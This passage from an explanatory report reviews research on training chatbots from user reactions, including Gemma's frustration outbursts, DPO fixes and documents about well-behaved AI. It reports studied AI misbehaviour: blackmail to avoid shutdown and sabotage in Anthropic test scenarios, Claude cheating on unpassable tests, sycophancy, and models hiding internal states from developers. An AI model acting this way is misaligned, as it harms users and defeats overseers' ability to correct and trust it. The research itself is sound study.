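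Selecting for joy had side effects too. The share of replies that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 49%, and the share that made off-topic requests for information rose from 3% to 8%. The share of insincere replies rose from 20% to 22.5%, too small a change to read much into.

### Why two signs of satisfaction can disagree

A customer who writes a long message may be enjoying the conversation or may be furious. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot sometimes got its answer by provoking people, though they didn't test this directly. Some invented figures for the torn coat show how it could happen:

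| Customer's reaction | After a polite reply | After an insult | Chance of writing 20 words or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleased | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Indifferent | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Angry | 10% | 80% | 60% |

With these figures, 18% of polite replies and 50% of insults get a long answer, so a classifier trained on length would rank the insult higher. But long answers from pleased customers follow 10% of polite replies and only 1% of insults, so a classifier trained on warmth would rank the polite reply higher.

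*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) proposes a similar hypothesis about chatbots that pressure people not to leave. Angry users might write more to complain or correct the bot, but they wouldn't enjoy it and probably wouldn't continue for long.

Affection may also lengthen conversations. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people who want a romance with a chatbot may talk to it longer whatever it writes. Still, a company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations can't tell from their length alone whether it is rewarding good help, quarrels or infatuation.

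### What the experiment leaves open

BlenderBot had about 3 billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. It made small talk and had no policies to enforce, such as rules on refunds. Its users were members of the public who chose to chat with it, and the researchers give few details about them. Nobody put the improved versions back online, so the results cover single replies read by crowdworkers, not whole conversations with users.

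The study also didn't measure accuracy or agreement with false claims, so some replies may have drawn joyful answers through sycophancy. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could keep a bot from discussing serious matters such as social injustice.

Choosing among 20 candidates limits both the benefit and the damage. A reply that the model would write once in 10,000 attempts can be chosen at most once in 500, because it has to be among the candidates first. Training on a reward model has no such limit and can make rare flattery common. But if a chat has gone so badly that 95% of the model's possible replies are hostile, and the model writes each candidate independently, the classifier will have only hostile replies to choose from 36% of the time.

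### Later training on real conversations

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between warm and long answers, so that result still comes from one small experiment. Later researchers have trained on conversations with far more capable models, but they have mostly used people's corrections rather than the warmth of their replies.

The closest successor is *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), which turns the emotion in the next message into a reward: +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. Each reply's reward depends on how it compares with other replies to the same conversation. But a user simulator writes the next message, so the method doesn't learn from real people's reactions.

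Work on real chats began with a broader idea of feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes extracting more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations and training models on them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) then directly trained models to make praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only a good or bad mark on each reply, not pairs of replies to compare. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna 7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one collection of chats and to 24.3 after training on another. Mistral 7B's score barely changed with the first collection, from −19.0 to −18.8, but rose to 11.7 with the second.

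Part of the trouble was that some users praised models for going along with improper requests, sometimes to coax them into further harmful tasks. The researchers found this by reading the prompts that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than random ones.

Praise is also scarce. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found it in 1.25% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In another 26.5%, users tried the same request again and told the model what to change. The team, which included Jason Weston from the BlenderBot study, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its replies using those messages, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. In a study with ten people, the trained model won 72.6% of comparisons with the original. On the researchers' automated test of user preference, the model gained 23.4 points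 when a reward model screened out poor rewrites, but only 2.5 points without that filter.

Joy seems an odd target for an assistant. From the same WildChat histories, Jin and colleagues estimated that 84.5% of sampled users preferred serious, formal and professional replies, and only 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) went back to scoring replies, using a reward model built from 186,000 replies labelled by how satisfied the user's next message seemed. Because outright praise made up about 1% of follow-ups, they also counted relevant follow-up questions as milder approval, which is close to BlenderBot's "any answer" signal. They report that training with this reward model improved maths, instruction following and creative writing, but tests of those skills wouldn't show whether the model had become ruder.

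Their results also show that a few unfair complaints can matter a lot. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels where this had happened. Without those corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The shop would need a similar check for complaints about correctly refused refunds.

A newer method does without scores. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how that changes the probability of each token in the reply it answered:

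$$A_i=\log q_i-\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the reply's $i$-th token without the user's next message in context, and $q_i$ is its probability with that message included. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the customer answers, "I'm not lying, look at the photo", the accusation should become less likely with that message in context, so training would discourage it. But training could also make the accusation more likely, because an angry message in the context can make a model harsher. The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. They saw mostly modest gains on general benchmarks, none of which measures hostility, though one model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts.

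Researchers disagree about how useful corrections are. Liu and colleagues found that replies rewritten using a user's complaint were not consistently better than replies written from scratch. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute this to how the replies were judged. In real conversations, their larger model fixed the user's problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a smaller model did so 53% and 26% of the time. When only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that reply 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The evidence from real conversations is shaky because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The experiment also tested rewriting rather than training, and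 the researchers had removed all praise from their data.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give a reason to leave out most praise. Their system splits each message into requirements that every good answer must meet, preferences that suit only some situations, and content that gives no clear direction for change. It trains a general component on the requirements and a separate one on the preferences, and ignores the rest. A bare "thank you" would probably be ignored, because it identifies nothing in the reply that the model could repeat. "You were so patient with me" names a quality, but the system would still have to determine whether all customers need patience or only those with a torn coat.

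## Gemma: correcting outbursts with 280 preference pairs

A small set of preference pairs can nearly eliminate emotional outbursts, at least in one model and one kind of conversation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that gives distressed replies when users keep rejecting its answers. Training it on 280 preference pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. Training it on calm replies alone, which is closer to what a developer with a collection of praised chats would do, didn't work.

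Neither experiment tests the shop's remedy. As in Jhaveri and colleagues' tests, Gemma mostly criticised itself and didn't insult users. The curated data were Gemma's own replies, which another model had scored and no customer had commented on.

### How the researchers provoked Gemma

In every test, the user gave the model a task and then rejected its answer, right or wrong. Most of the 4,000 replies from each model came from number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model had to reach 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150, and was falsely told that a solution existed. After each attempt the user wrote something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Other tests used insults or sarcasm, simple questions such as what the capital of France is, and real requests from WildChat. The model replied three to eight times in each conversation.

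Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative passage in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, and giving up in frustration scored 3 or 4. Soligo and colleagues counted 5 or more as high frustration. Near the top of the scale, Gemma's text broke down into capitals, crying emojis and sentence fragments. GPT-5 mini rescored 260 replies and came within one point of Claude 78% of the time.

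On the longest puzzles, Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth, and over 70% of those conversations reached high frustration. Google's Gemini models showed a milder form of the same pattern. Less than 1% of conversations with the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models reached high frustration.

An impossible puzzle alone didn't cause this. When the user wrote "Okay" or "Go on" instead of rejecting the answer, Gemma's average stayed at about 1.7. Gemma's own earlier replies made the frustration worse. About 80% of its fifth replies showed high frustration in the full conversation, compared with about 14% when its earlier replies were removed from the context but the rejections were kept.

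The problem seems to come largely from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had both kinds of model continue a reply that opened neutrally. High frustration appeared in 6% of continuations from Gemma's assistant version and 2% from its base version, but in none from the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo.

### Building and testing the pairs

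The researchers got calm replies from Gemma by adding reassurance to the puzzle prompts. For example, they told it that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win. This cut its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. The researchers kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, and deleted the reassurance from the prompts. They then paired 280 calm replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles at the same point in the conversation. Most of the frustrated replies were fairly mild, with 247 scoring 3 or 4 and 33 scoring 5 or more. Finally, they trained Gemma on these pairs with one pass of DPO.

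A shop could use the kind comments it receives in place of the reassurance used here. It could add them to the context of old refund disputes, have the assistant answer again, and keep the polite answers. It would then pair each polite answer with the original hostile one and train the assistant on these pairs, leaving the comments out of the prompt. Nobody has tested whether kind comments would produce polite answers as effectively as reassurance did.

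The training pairs came only from number puzzles, but the fall from 35% to 0.3% is an average over all the tests, including the simple questions and WildChat requests. Gemma's scores in maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't drop. Another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration in about 50 open-ended conversations, and the trained Gemma showed these emotions about as much as Llama 70B and Qwen 32B did. Anger is the closest of the four to the shop's problem, but the original Gemma scored worst of the models on every emotion except anger, so this is weak evidence about a hostile model.

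The training was better at preventing outbursts than at ending them. When the researchers cut the last 200 tokens from extremely frustrated replies and had the trained model finish them, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. A shop that trained its assistant this way might still have to start a new chat after an outburst.

### Why calm replies alone didn't work

Soligo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma without preference pairs, using 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary training examples. This training used more data than the DPO version, went through it twice and changed the weights more at each step, but frustration didn't fall, even on number puzzles. A variant that imitated an enthusiastic teacher showed slightly more frustration than the original model.

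The lack of contrast may explain this. Calm and frustrated replies have a lot in common, and some of the calm ones weren't very calm. One with a score of 0 includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase", while the frustrated reply in the same pair includes "I am deeply frustrated with my repeated failures". Training a model to imitate the calm reply makes everything in it more likely, including the grovelling. DPO trains on the difference between the two replies, so what they share should have less effect. By the same reasoning, a shop that trained only on praised replies would reinforce all the assistant's habits in those chats without showing it which ones to drop in a dispute.

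Another possible explanation is length. The table shows replies to puzzles where the user's rejections were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

| Version of Gemma | Average length | Share made up of words, not numbers or symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 447 | 49.2% |
| Trained on 280 pairs | 433 | 50.3% |
| Trained on 650 calm replies | 836 | 58.9% |
| Trained on teacher-style replies | 1,074 | 68.5% |

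Since the judge scored the most negative passage, a longer reply had more chances to score highly. Suppose every 100 words carry a 5% chance of an outburst, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one outburst in a reply of $n$ words is then

$$P = 1 - 0.95^{\,n/100}$$

This gives 20% for the original Gemma, 35% for the version trained on 650 calm replies and 42% for the teacher version. Imitation could therefore have made outbursts rarer per word without reducing the share of frustrated replies.

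Soligo and colleagues consider length a partial explanation, but they didn't test this by holding length constant. The calm replies used for training were shorter than Gemma's usual answers to the same puzzles (an average of 380 words, against 698). They also contained far more prose and less arithmetic, which may be what Gemma learned from them.

### Calm replies that did work

Later research suggests that contrasting pairs aren't essential. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a prompt under pressure as they would without it. According to a blog post by Shah, the team applied this to Gemma 3 27B using conversations in which repeated rejection had raised a reply's frustration score to 5 or more. They kept each conversation as the input and replaced the frustrated reply with a calm one, usually the answer Gemma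 gave when it saw only the original question. The training set had 1,868 of these examples and an equal amount of ordinary data, and no replies were marked as bad.

Training cut Gemma's average frustration over 20 rounds of rejection by 86%. The share of final replies that scored 5 or more for frustration fell to zero, from 62% on one set of questions and 89% on the other. The team had also given Gemma a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. Its use of the command fell from 49% to 0% of maths conversations and from 36% to 1.6% of WildChat ones. Training on ordinary data alone also reduced frustration somewhat, so the calm replies don't account for the whole improvement.

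The two studies differ in the number of examples, the size of the training steps and the source of the calm replies, so it's hard to say why one succeeded and the other failed. The last difference bears directly on the shop. Soligo and colleagues took calm replies from conversations in which Gemma had stayed calm throughout, while Shah's team put calm replies into conversations in which Gemma had broken down. Positive examples may be enough if they cover the situations where the model goes wrong, but praised chats rarely do. Staff could do better by writing polite replies to the disputes in which the assistant turned hostile.

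This method may also teach a model to ignore objections, since most of its target replies answer the original question as if nobody had objected. In Shah's example, the trained Gemma responds to the thirteenth rejection by solving the same puzzle again. This is reasonable because its answer is correct, but it would be less reasonable if the user's objection were valid.

The effect on safety is unclear, because the blog post and the paper contradict each other. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, one measure rose from 49% to 87% after the calm training. Shah reports it as the share of requests that Gemma refused, which would be a large improvement. Gautam and colleagues report it as the share of attacks that succeeded, and suggest that Gemma had learned to keep engaging calmly when it should have refused. Training aimed at such attacks raised the same measure only from 49% to 51%, which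 doesn't show which report is correct. Anyone copying the method would have to test refusals separately.

### Encouragement without training

Before training Gemma, Shah's team tried changing only the conversation. When the user wrote "Great effort! You're getting closer!" while still rejecting the answer, Gemma deleted itself about a quarter as often on maths puzzles. But encouraged conversations that lasted all 20 rounds ended with more frustration than those with neutral rejections. Shah compares this to a pressure cooker, with encouragement keeping frustration from showing until it bursts out.

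Selection bias could produce the same result. With neutral rejections, about half of the maths conversations ended in self-deletion. Those were probably the ones with the most expressed frustration, so the conversations that reached round 20 would be calmer. Encouragement kept more of the high-frustration conversations going, which would raise the average frustration at the end even if it made no conversation worse.

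Rewriting Gemma's earlier replies to sound calm helped only temporarily. Once the rejections resumed, the frustration score returned to 5 or more within five to seven rounds. Insults such as "Are you stupid?" caused no more frustration than neutral rejections, but they led Gemma to blame the user more and itself less, which is the closest these experiments come to hostile output. The frustration score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of blame, so a lower score doesn't show how training affected replies that blame the user.

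### Removing a state or hiding it

Soligo and colleagues warn that training against emotional language could hide an internal state without removing it. A more capable model might learn to sound calm while something like anger towards the user still affected what it did. Its developers would then lose a warning sign. In the shop, for example, the assistant might stop insulting customers but quietly give them worse help.

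To check for this in Gemma, the researchers limited which layers the training could change. Gemma processes text through 62 layers in sequence, and the last ones are closest to the step where it chooses words. Training only the layers from 40 onwards did little, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all 62. If DPO had changed only the wording, training the last layers should have been enough.

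They also measured emotion inside the model, using the words that its middle layers favoured. For each emotion $e$, such as anger or sadness, the basic score is

$$s_e=\frac{1}{|V_e|}\sum_{v\in V_e}\frac{\ell_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $V_e$ is a list of words for that emotion, and $\ell_v$ is how strongly the activations favour the word $v$. The mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ come from ordinary chats, so a score of 1 means the activations favour the emotion's words one standard deviation more than usual. In frustrated conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original Gemma and 0.5 in the trained one.

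Both results suggest that the training changed more than Gemma's wording, but neither rules out a hidden emotional state. The score depends on emotional words, which the training had just made less likely, so it would miss any state that changed Gemma's behaviour without making such words more likely. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect, because there is little to check the measurement against except the text.

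Gautam and colleagues tried training Gemma's internal states directly, by making its activations under rejection match its activations without rejection. All three versions made distress worse. They think this happened because the methods compared activations on the text that both prompts shared, whereas frustration develops in the replies.

Anthropic's research is further evidence that a model's internal state can affect its behaviour without showing in its text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They used the stories to find a direction for each emotion, much like Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction. They then steered Claude along these directions during programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated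 about 5% of the time when steered away from desperation and about 70% when steered towards it. In one example of Claude cheating while steered towards desperation, its text contains no clear sign of desperation.

The researchers added the desperation themselves, so this doesn't show that DPO leaves a hidden state behind. They also found no lasting mood in Claude. The directions represented whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, although the model could still draw on earlier passages. Jhaveri and colleagues saw no increase in misbehaviour when they steered Gemma towards desperation, so the effect may not carry over between models. A critique, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), calls part of the evidence mixed because Claude's representations change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things.

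A more immediate risk for the shop is that flattery could replace the insults. In the same study, steering Claude towards happy, loving or calm states made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. Claude normally disagreed politely with a user who claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, but with strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift. Training on kind replies might shift an assistant in the same direction. The trained Gemma did no worse than the original on a test of common misconceptions, but that test doesn't measure whether it gives in to a customer who is wrong.

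### Gemma 4

In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah report that the newer Gemma 4's frustration rises with repeated rejection but stays far below Gemma 3's, and that Gemma 4 never deleted itself. When they rewrote each model's first six replies to sound frustrated, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, but Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply in its next replies. DPO had not given Gemma 3 that ability to recover.

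Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it replies, which gives another way to look for hidden distress. A model that had learned to hide frustration might reason in a frustrated way and then reply calmly. Gemma 4's replies instead grew more frustrated while its reasoning stayed analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, and training could have removed frustrated language from Gemma 4's reasoning too. Dhoot and Shah don't know what changed between the two Gemma versions, so Gemma 4's calm can't be attributed to any particular method, such as preference pairs or calm examples.

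## Claude: training on what people write about AI

Language models train on a lot of writing about earlier language models, and much of it is complaints. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, thinks these complaints affect how newer models behave. If she is right, a developer might get the opposite effect through route (b), training on kind comments as text. The closest experiments used documents and stories about AI rather than thanks from customers, and they mostly tested for serious misconduct such as blackmail.

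### Askell's account

Askell says newer Claude models can fall into "criticism spirals". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*, she means the model expects negative feedback before it has properly started a task, so it hedges, apologises too much or agrees too easily. She blames public discussion of earlier models, which is full of complaints about errors and accusations that a company has "nerfed" (weakened) its model. TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, reports that she finds the older Claude Opus 3 more psychologically secure than recent models. In the Hard Fork podcast episode *Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI? + Amanda Askell Explains Claude's New Constitution* (2026), she imagined that a model reading the internet would feel "always judged".

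The claim that newer models hedge and apologise more rests on Askell's observation. She knows Claude well, but these accounts include no measurements. Her explanation is a conjecture, because successive models differ in many ways besides the complaints in their training data. The training that turns a base model into an assistant could also be responsible, as it seems to be for much of Gemma's frustration. On Hard Fork, Askell mentions another possible source. Models train mostly on ordinary human writing, and people who get a coding problem wrong often write that they are annoyed with themselves.

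A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the complaints and one without. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Askell's account is about a model that grovels. If she is right, kind comments could make an anxious assistant more direct, but that is little evidence of how they would affect one that insults people.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

Anthropic has tested a related idea on Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it works on its own and could reach its goal by doing harm. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

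The researchers suspected a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They thought that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the safety training had become attached to the Claude character.

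To change what the model fell back on, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes documents that resemble ordinary internet text, and the developer trains another model to predict them, with the same objective as route (b). Some of the documents were blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then on general chats, and they trained a comparison model on the chats alone.

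Training on a large set of documents that emphasised stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which favours the model's high-scoring replies.

One batch of about 12,000 stories was close to the shop's problem. Many are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. The researchers wrote the batch to show good "mental health": the AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thinking. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked. The reductions in misconduct also don't measure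 how Claude treats an angry customer.

The comparison model skipped the document stage instead of training on neutral documents, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training itself.

In the earlier formula about types of speaker, training on documents could change the starting weights in every chat. Suppose it cut the hostile speaker's starting weight in a refund dispute from 20% to 5%. If the assistant then called the customer a liar, which the hostile speaker is fifty times as likely to do, that weight would rise to about 72%, compared with 93% without the training. With these invented numbers, the training makes a first insult less likely but doesn't do much to reduce the hostile speaker's weight after one.

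### Reasons and demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chat transcripts to compare the effects of showing good behaviour and explaining it. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude avoids harm in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
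| Claude avoids harm and reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More transcripts with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as opposing deception and being open about uncertainty. They deleted the instructions before training, as Soligo and colleagues did with their reassurance to Gemma. When they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, the results were similar, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

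The advice transcripts produced the most impressive result because they least resemble the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The model trained on them also did best on Anthropic's broader check for misaligned behaviour. But the subject matter alone had little effect. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the model still took harmful actions 19% of the time.

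The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model (a kind of reward model) that Anthropic used in training. This worked even less well than the plain demonstrations in the second row. They think the preference model was unreliable in these unusual situations. Customers' ratings could have the same weakness if few of them come from disputes.

Training on these transcripts is closer to imitating praised replies than to training on comments. We can only infer from these results that explaining reasons also helps in documents. Kutasov and colleagues did compare the two formats for teaching the constitution's contents, and documents worked better than questions and answers with the same information. They suggest that a model usually learns facts from documents, while chat examples may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

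### Experiments on AI text in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see how training on text about AI affects them. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

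The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one. They had written training documents to match only some of the scenarios.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matched scenarios | Harmful choices, unmatched scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
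| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports part of Askell's account, since ordinary writing about AI made this model choose the harmful action more often. But the filter removed all kinds of writing about AI, from news to science fiction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of users' complaints.

The good documents did far more than the filter. They still helped after the researchers had turned the models into assistants. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the good documents chose harm 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to start again. The documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

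After assistant training, the model that had trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Tice and colleagues' other results are less encouraging for a shop. General stories with a pleasant AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, even though the stories contained 881 million tokens. Tice and colleagues suggest that plots and scenery took up most of the text, or that small models can't generalise from low-stakes kindness. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because they described the AI's reasons or because Claude is a far more capable model. The good documents also hardly changed standard personality scores,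 which include agreeableness, so a model can become much less willing to do serious harm without becoming noticeably nicer.

The tests were simple choices between two actions, and the researchers trained each model only once because of the cost. Such documents also seem to offer little protection against later bad training. Tice and colleagues found that their documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with Llama 3.3 70B, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. So if the shop later trained its assistant on scores that favoured rude replies, it couldn't rely on documents about kind assistants to cancel the effect.

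### What models learn about their users

A thank-you note gives more information about the user than about the assistant. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on descriptions of the people who use AI. They created four sets of about 12,000 documents from the same scenarios and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each. Each set gave a different main reason why people use chatbots: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own goals fairly or simply to finish a task.

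The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with 2% or less for the other copies and the original model. Even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

This is closer to the shop's problem than blackmail is, because an assistant that calls a customer a liar has assumed bad intent. When Kumar and colleagues trained models on accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, the models didn't become nearly as suspicious of users. The motives attributed to people in the text seem to have mattered more than its gloomy mood.

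Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether text about well-meaning customers would make a suspicious assistant less suspicious. They started each copy from the original Qwen, which already trusted nearly everyone who made a harmless request, so there was almost nothing for that text to improve.

Too much trust is also a problem. In one game, the model could send another player up to $10, which the experimenters tripled, and the other player could return some of the money. After seeing ten exchanges in which a player had returned little, the copy trained on helpful users still sent about $4.30 on average, while the copy trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing. Oddly, both copies sent nothing after seeing only three such exchanges. Still, a shop that trains its assistant to think well of customers should check how it treats dishonest ones, such as a customer who tore the coat himself.

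### The argument about cruel chats

If hostile text about people can make a model suspicious, cruel chats might make poor training data. That would fit an unproven Reddit theory about why Anthropic barred sustained cruelty towards Claude in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that, according to the company, the rule covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

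Anthropic gives different reasons. NDTV paraphrases the company as saying the rule is mostly a practical safeguard, because Claude learns to mimic human language. That reason could apply to a single chat as easily as to training. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* links the rule to Anthropic's August 2025 decision to let some Claude models end abusive conversations. The company described that decision as an easy precaution in case models have welfare that matters, and ending conversations will remain the main way it enforces the rule.

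Cruel chats could reach Claude's training data. Since October 2025, people with consumer accounts have chosen whether Anthropic may use their chats to improve its models, according to the website AI Hackers. But the company could remove abusive chats before training, so it wouldn't need a ban to keep them out.

An abusive chat's value as training data also depends on which parts the model learns to write. Training on the whole transcript teaches it to produce the abuse as well as the answer. Training only on a calm reply to the abuse could be useful, as Gautam and colleagues' work on Gemma suggests, so a shop has reason to keep some chats with angry customers.

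### From stories to thank-you notes

Even a fairly specific thank-you note, such as "You were so patient with me", leaves out the torn coat, the accusation the assistant avoided making and why it avoided it. Tice and colleagues' good documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, but thank-you notes rarely mention what the assistant chose not to do.

The shop's 3,841 kind comments also contain much less text than the stories. If they averaged 15 tokens each, they would total about 58,000 tokens. Kutasov and colleagues' smallest reported set of stories had 14 million, roughly 240 times as many.

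Training on raw comments could also damage the assistant's style. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), models fine-tuned on raw human-written documents often produced something like web text instead of answering instructions. The documents didn't cause broad misalignment, but artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did, making up to about 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. That experiment was about spreading bad behaviour, but it suggests that a text's form matters as well as its content. Anthropic followed its document training with chat training, and a shop that trained on comments would probably need to do the same.

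The comments might be more useful as material for better documents. The shop could give the comment about patience and the original chat to a writer or another language model. The writer could turn them into a story in which a customer reports a torn coat and gets angry, and the assistant asks for a photo instead of accusing her. The story would explain that most customers are honest and that a photo would show whether the coat was torn. It could also show the assistant politely refusing a refund that the policy doesn't allow, a situation that kind comments alone would rarely cover.

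To find out whether the stories helped, the shop would need two more copies of the assistant, one trained on the raw comments and one on the same amount of neutral text. It could then test all three on refund disputes that don't appear in any of the training data.

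## Meta's assistant: training for love reactions

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's assistant on approval from real users. They turned heart reactions into a score, trained models to raise it, and compared the models in live use. This is route (d), praise as a score, and one of the live tests closest to the shop's remedy. The study shows how training on hearts changes an assistant's manner and usefulness, but not whether it stops insults, because Meta's assistant was already polite.

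### Why Meta chose hearts

People using the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts are rare, but the chatbot has so many users that Meta still collects many of them.

To check the link with satisfaction, the researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rate of love reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. The results are also only correlations. People who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to leave love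 reactions and to come back.

### Predicting a heart

The team built a reward model called P[Love] from Llama 3 8B, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Each example contained the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns. Training minimised

$$L=-\left[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a heart. Hearts were a hundred times as common in the training set as in real use, which inflates $p$, so the scores are better for comparing replies than for estimating how likely a heart is.

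P[Love] scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of Meta's model, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts in live use. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to raise the score, so the correlation doesn't show that P[Love] would remain accurate once a model was trained to do so. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers expected it to help only with tone and style.

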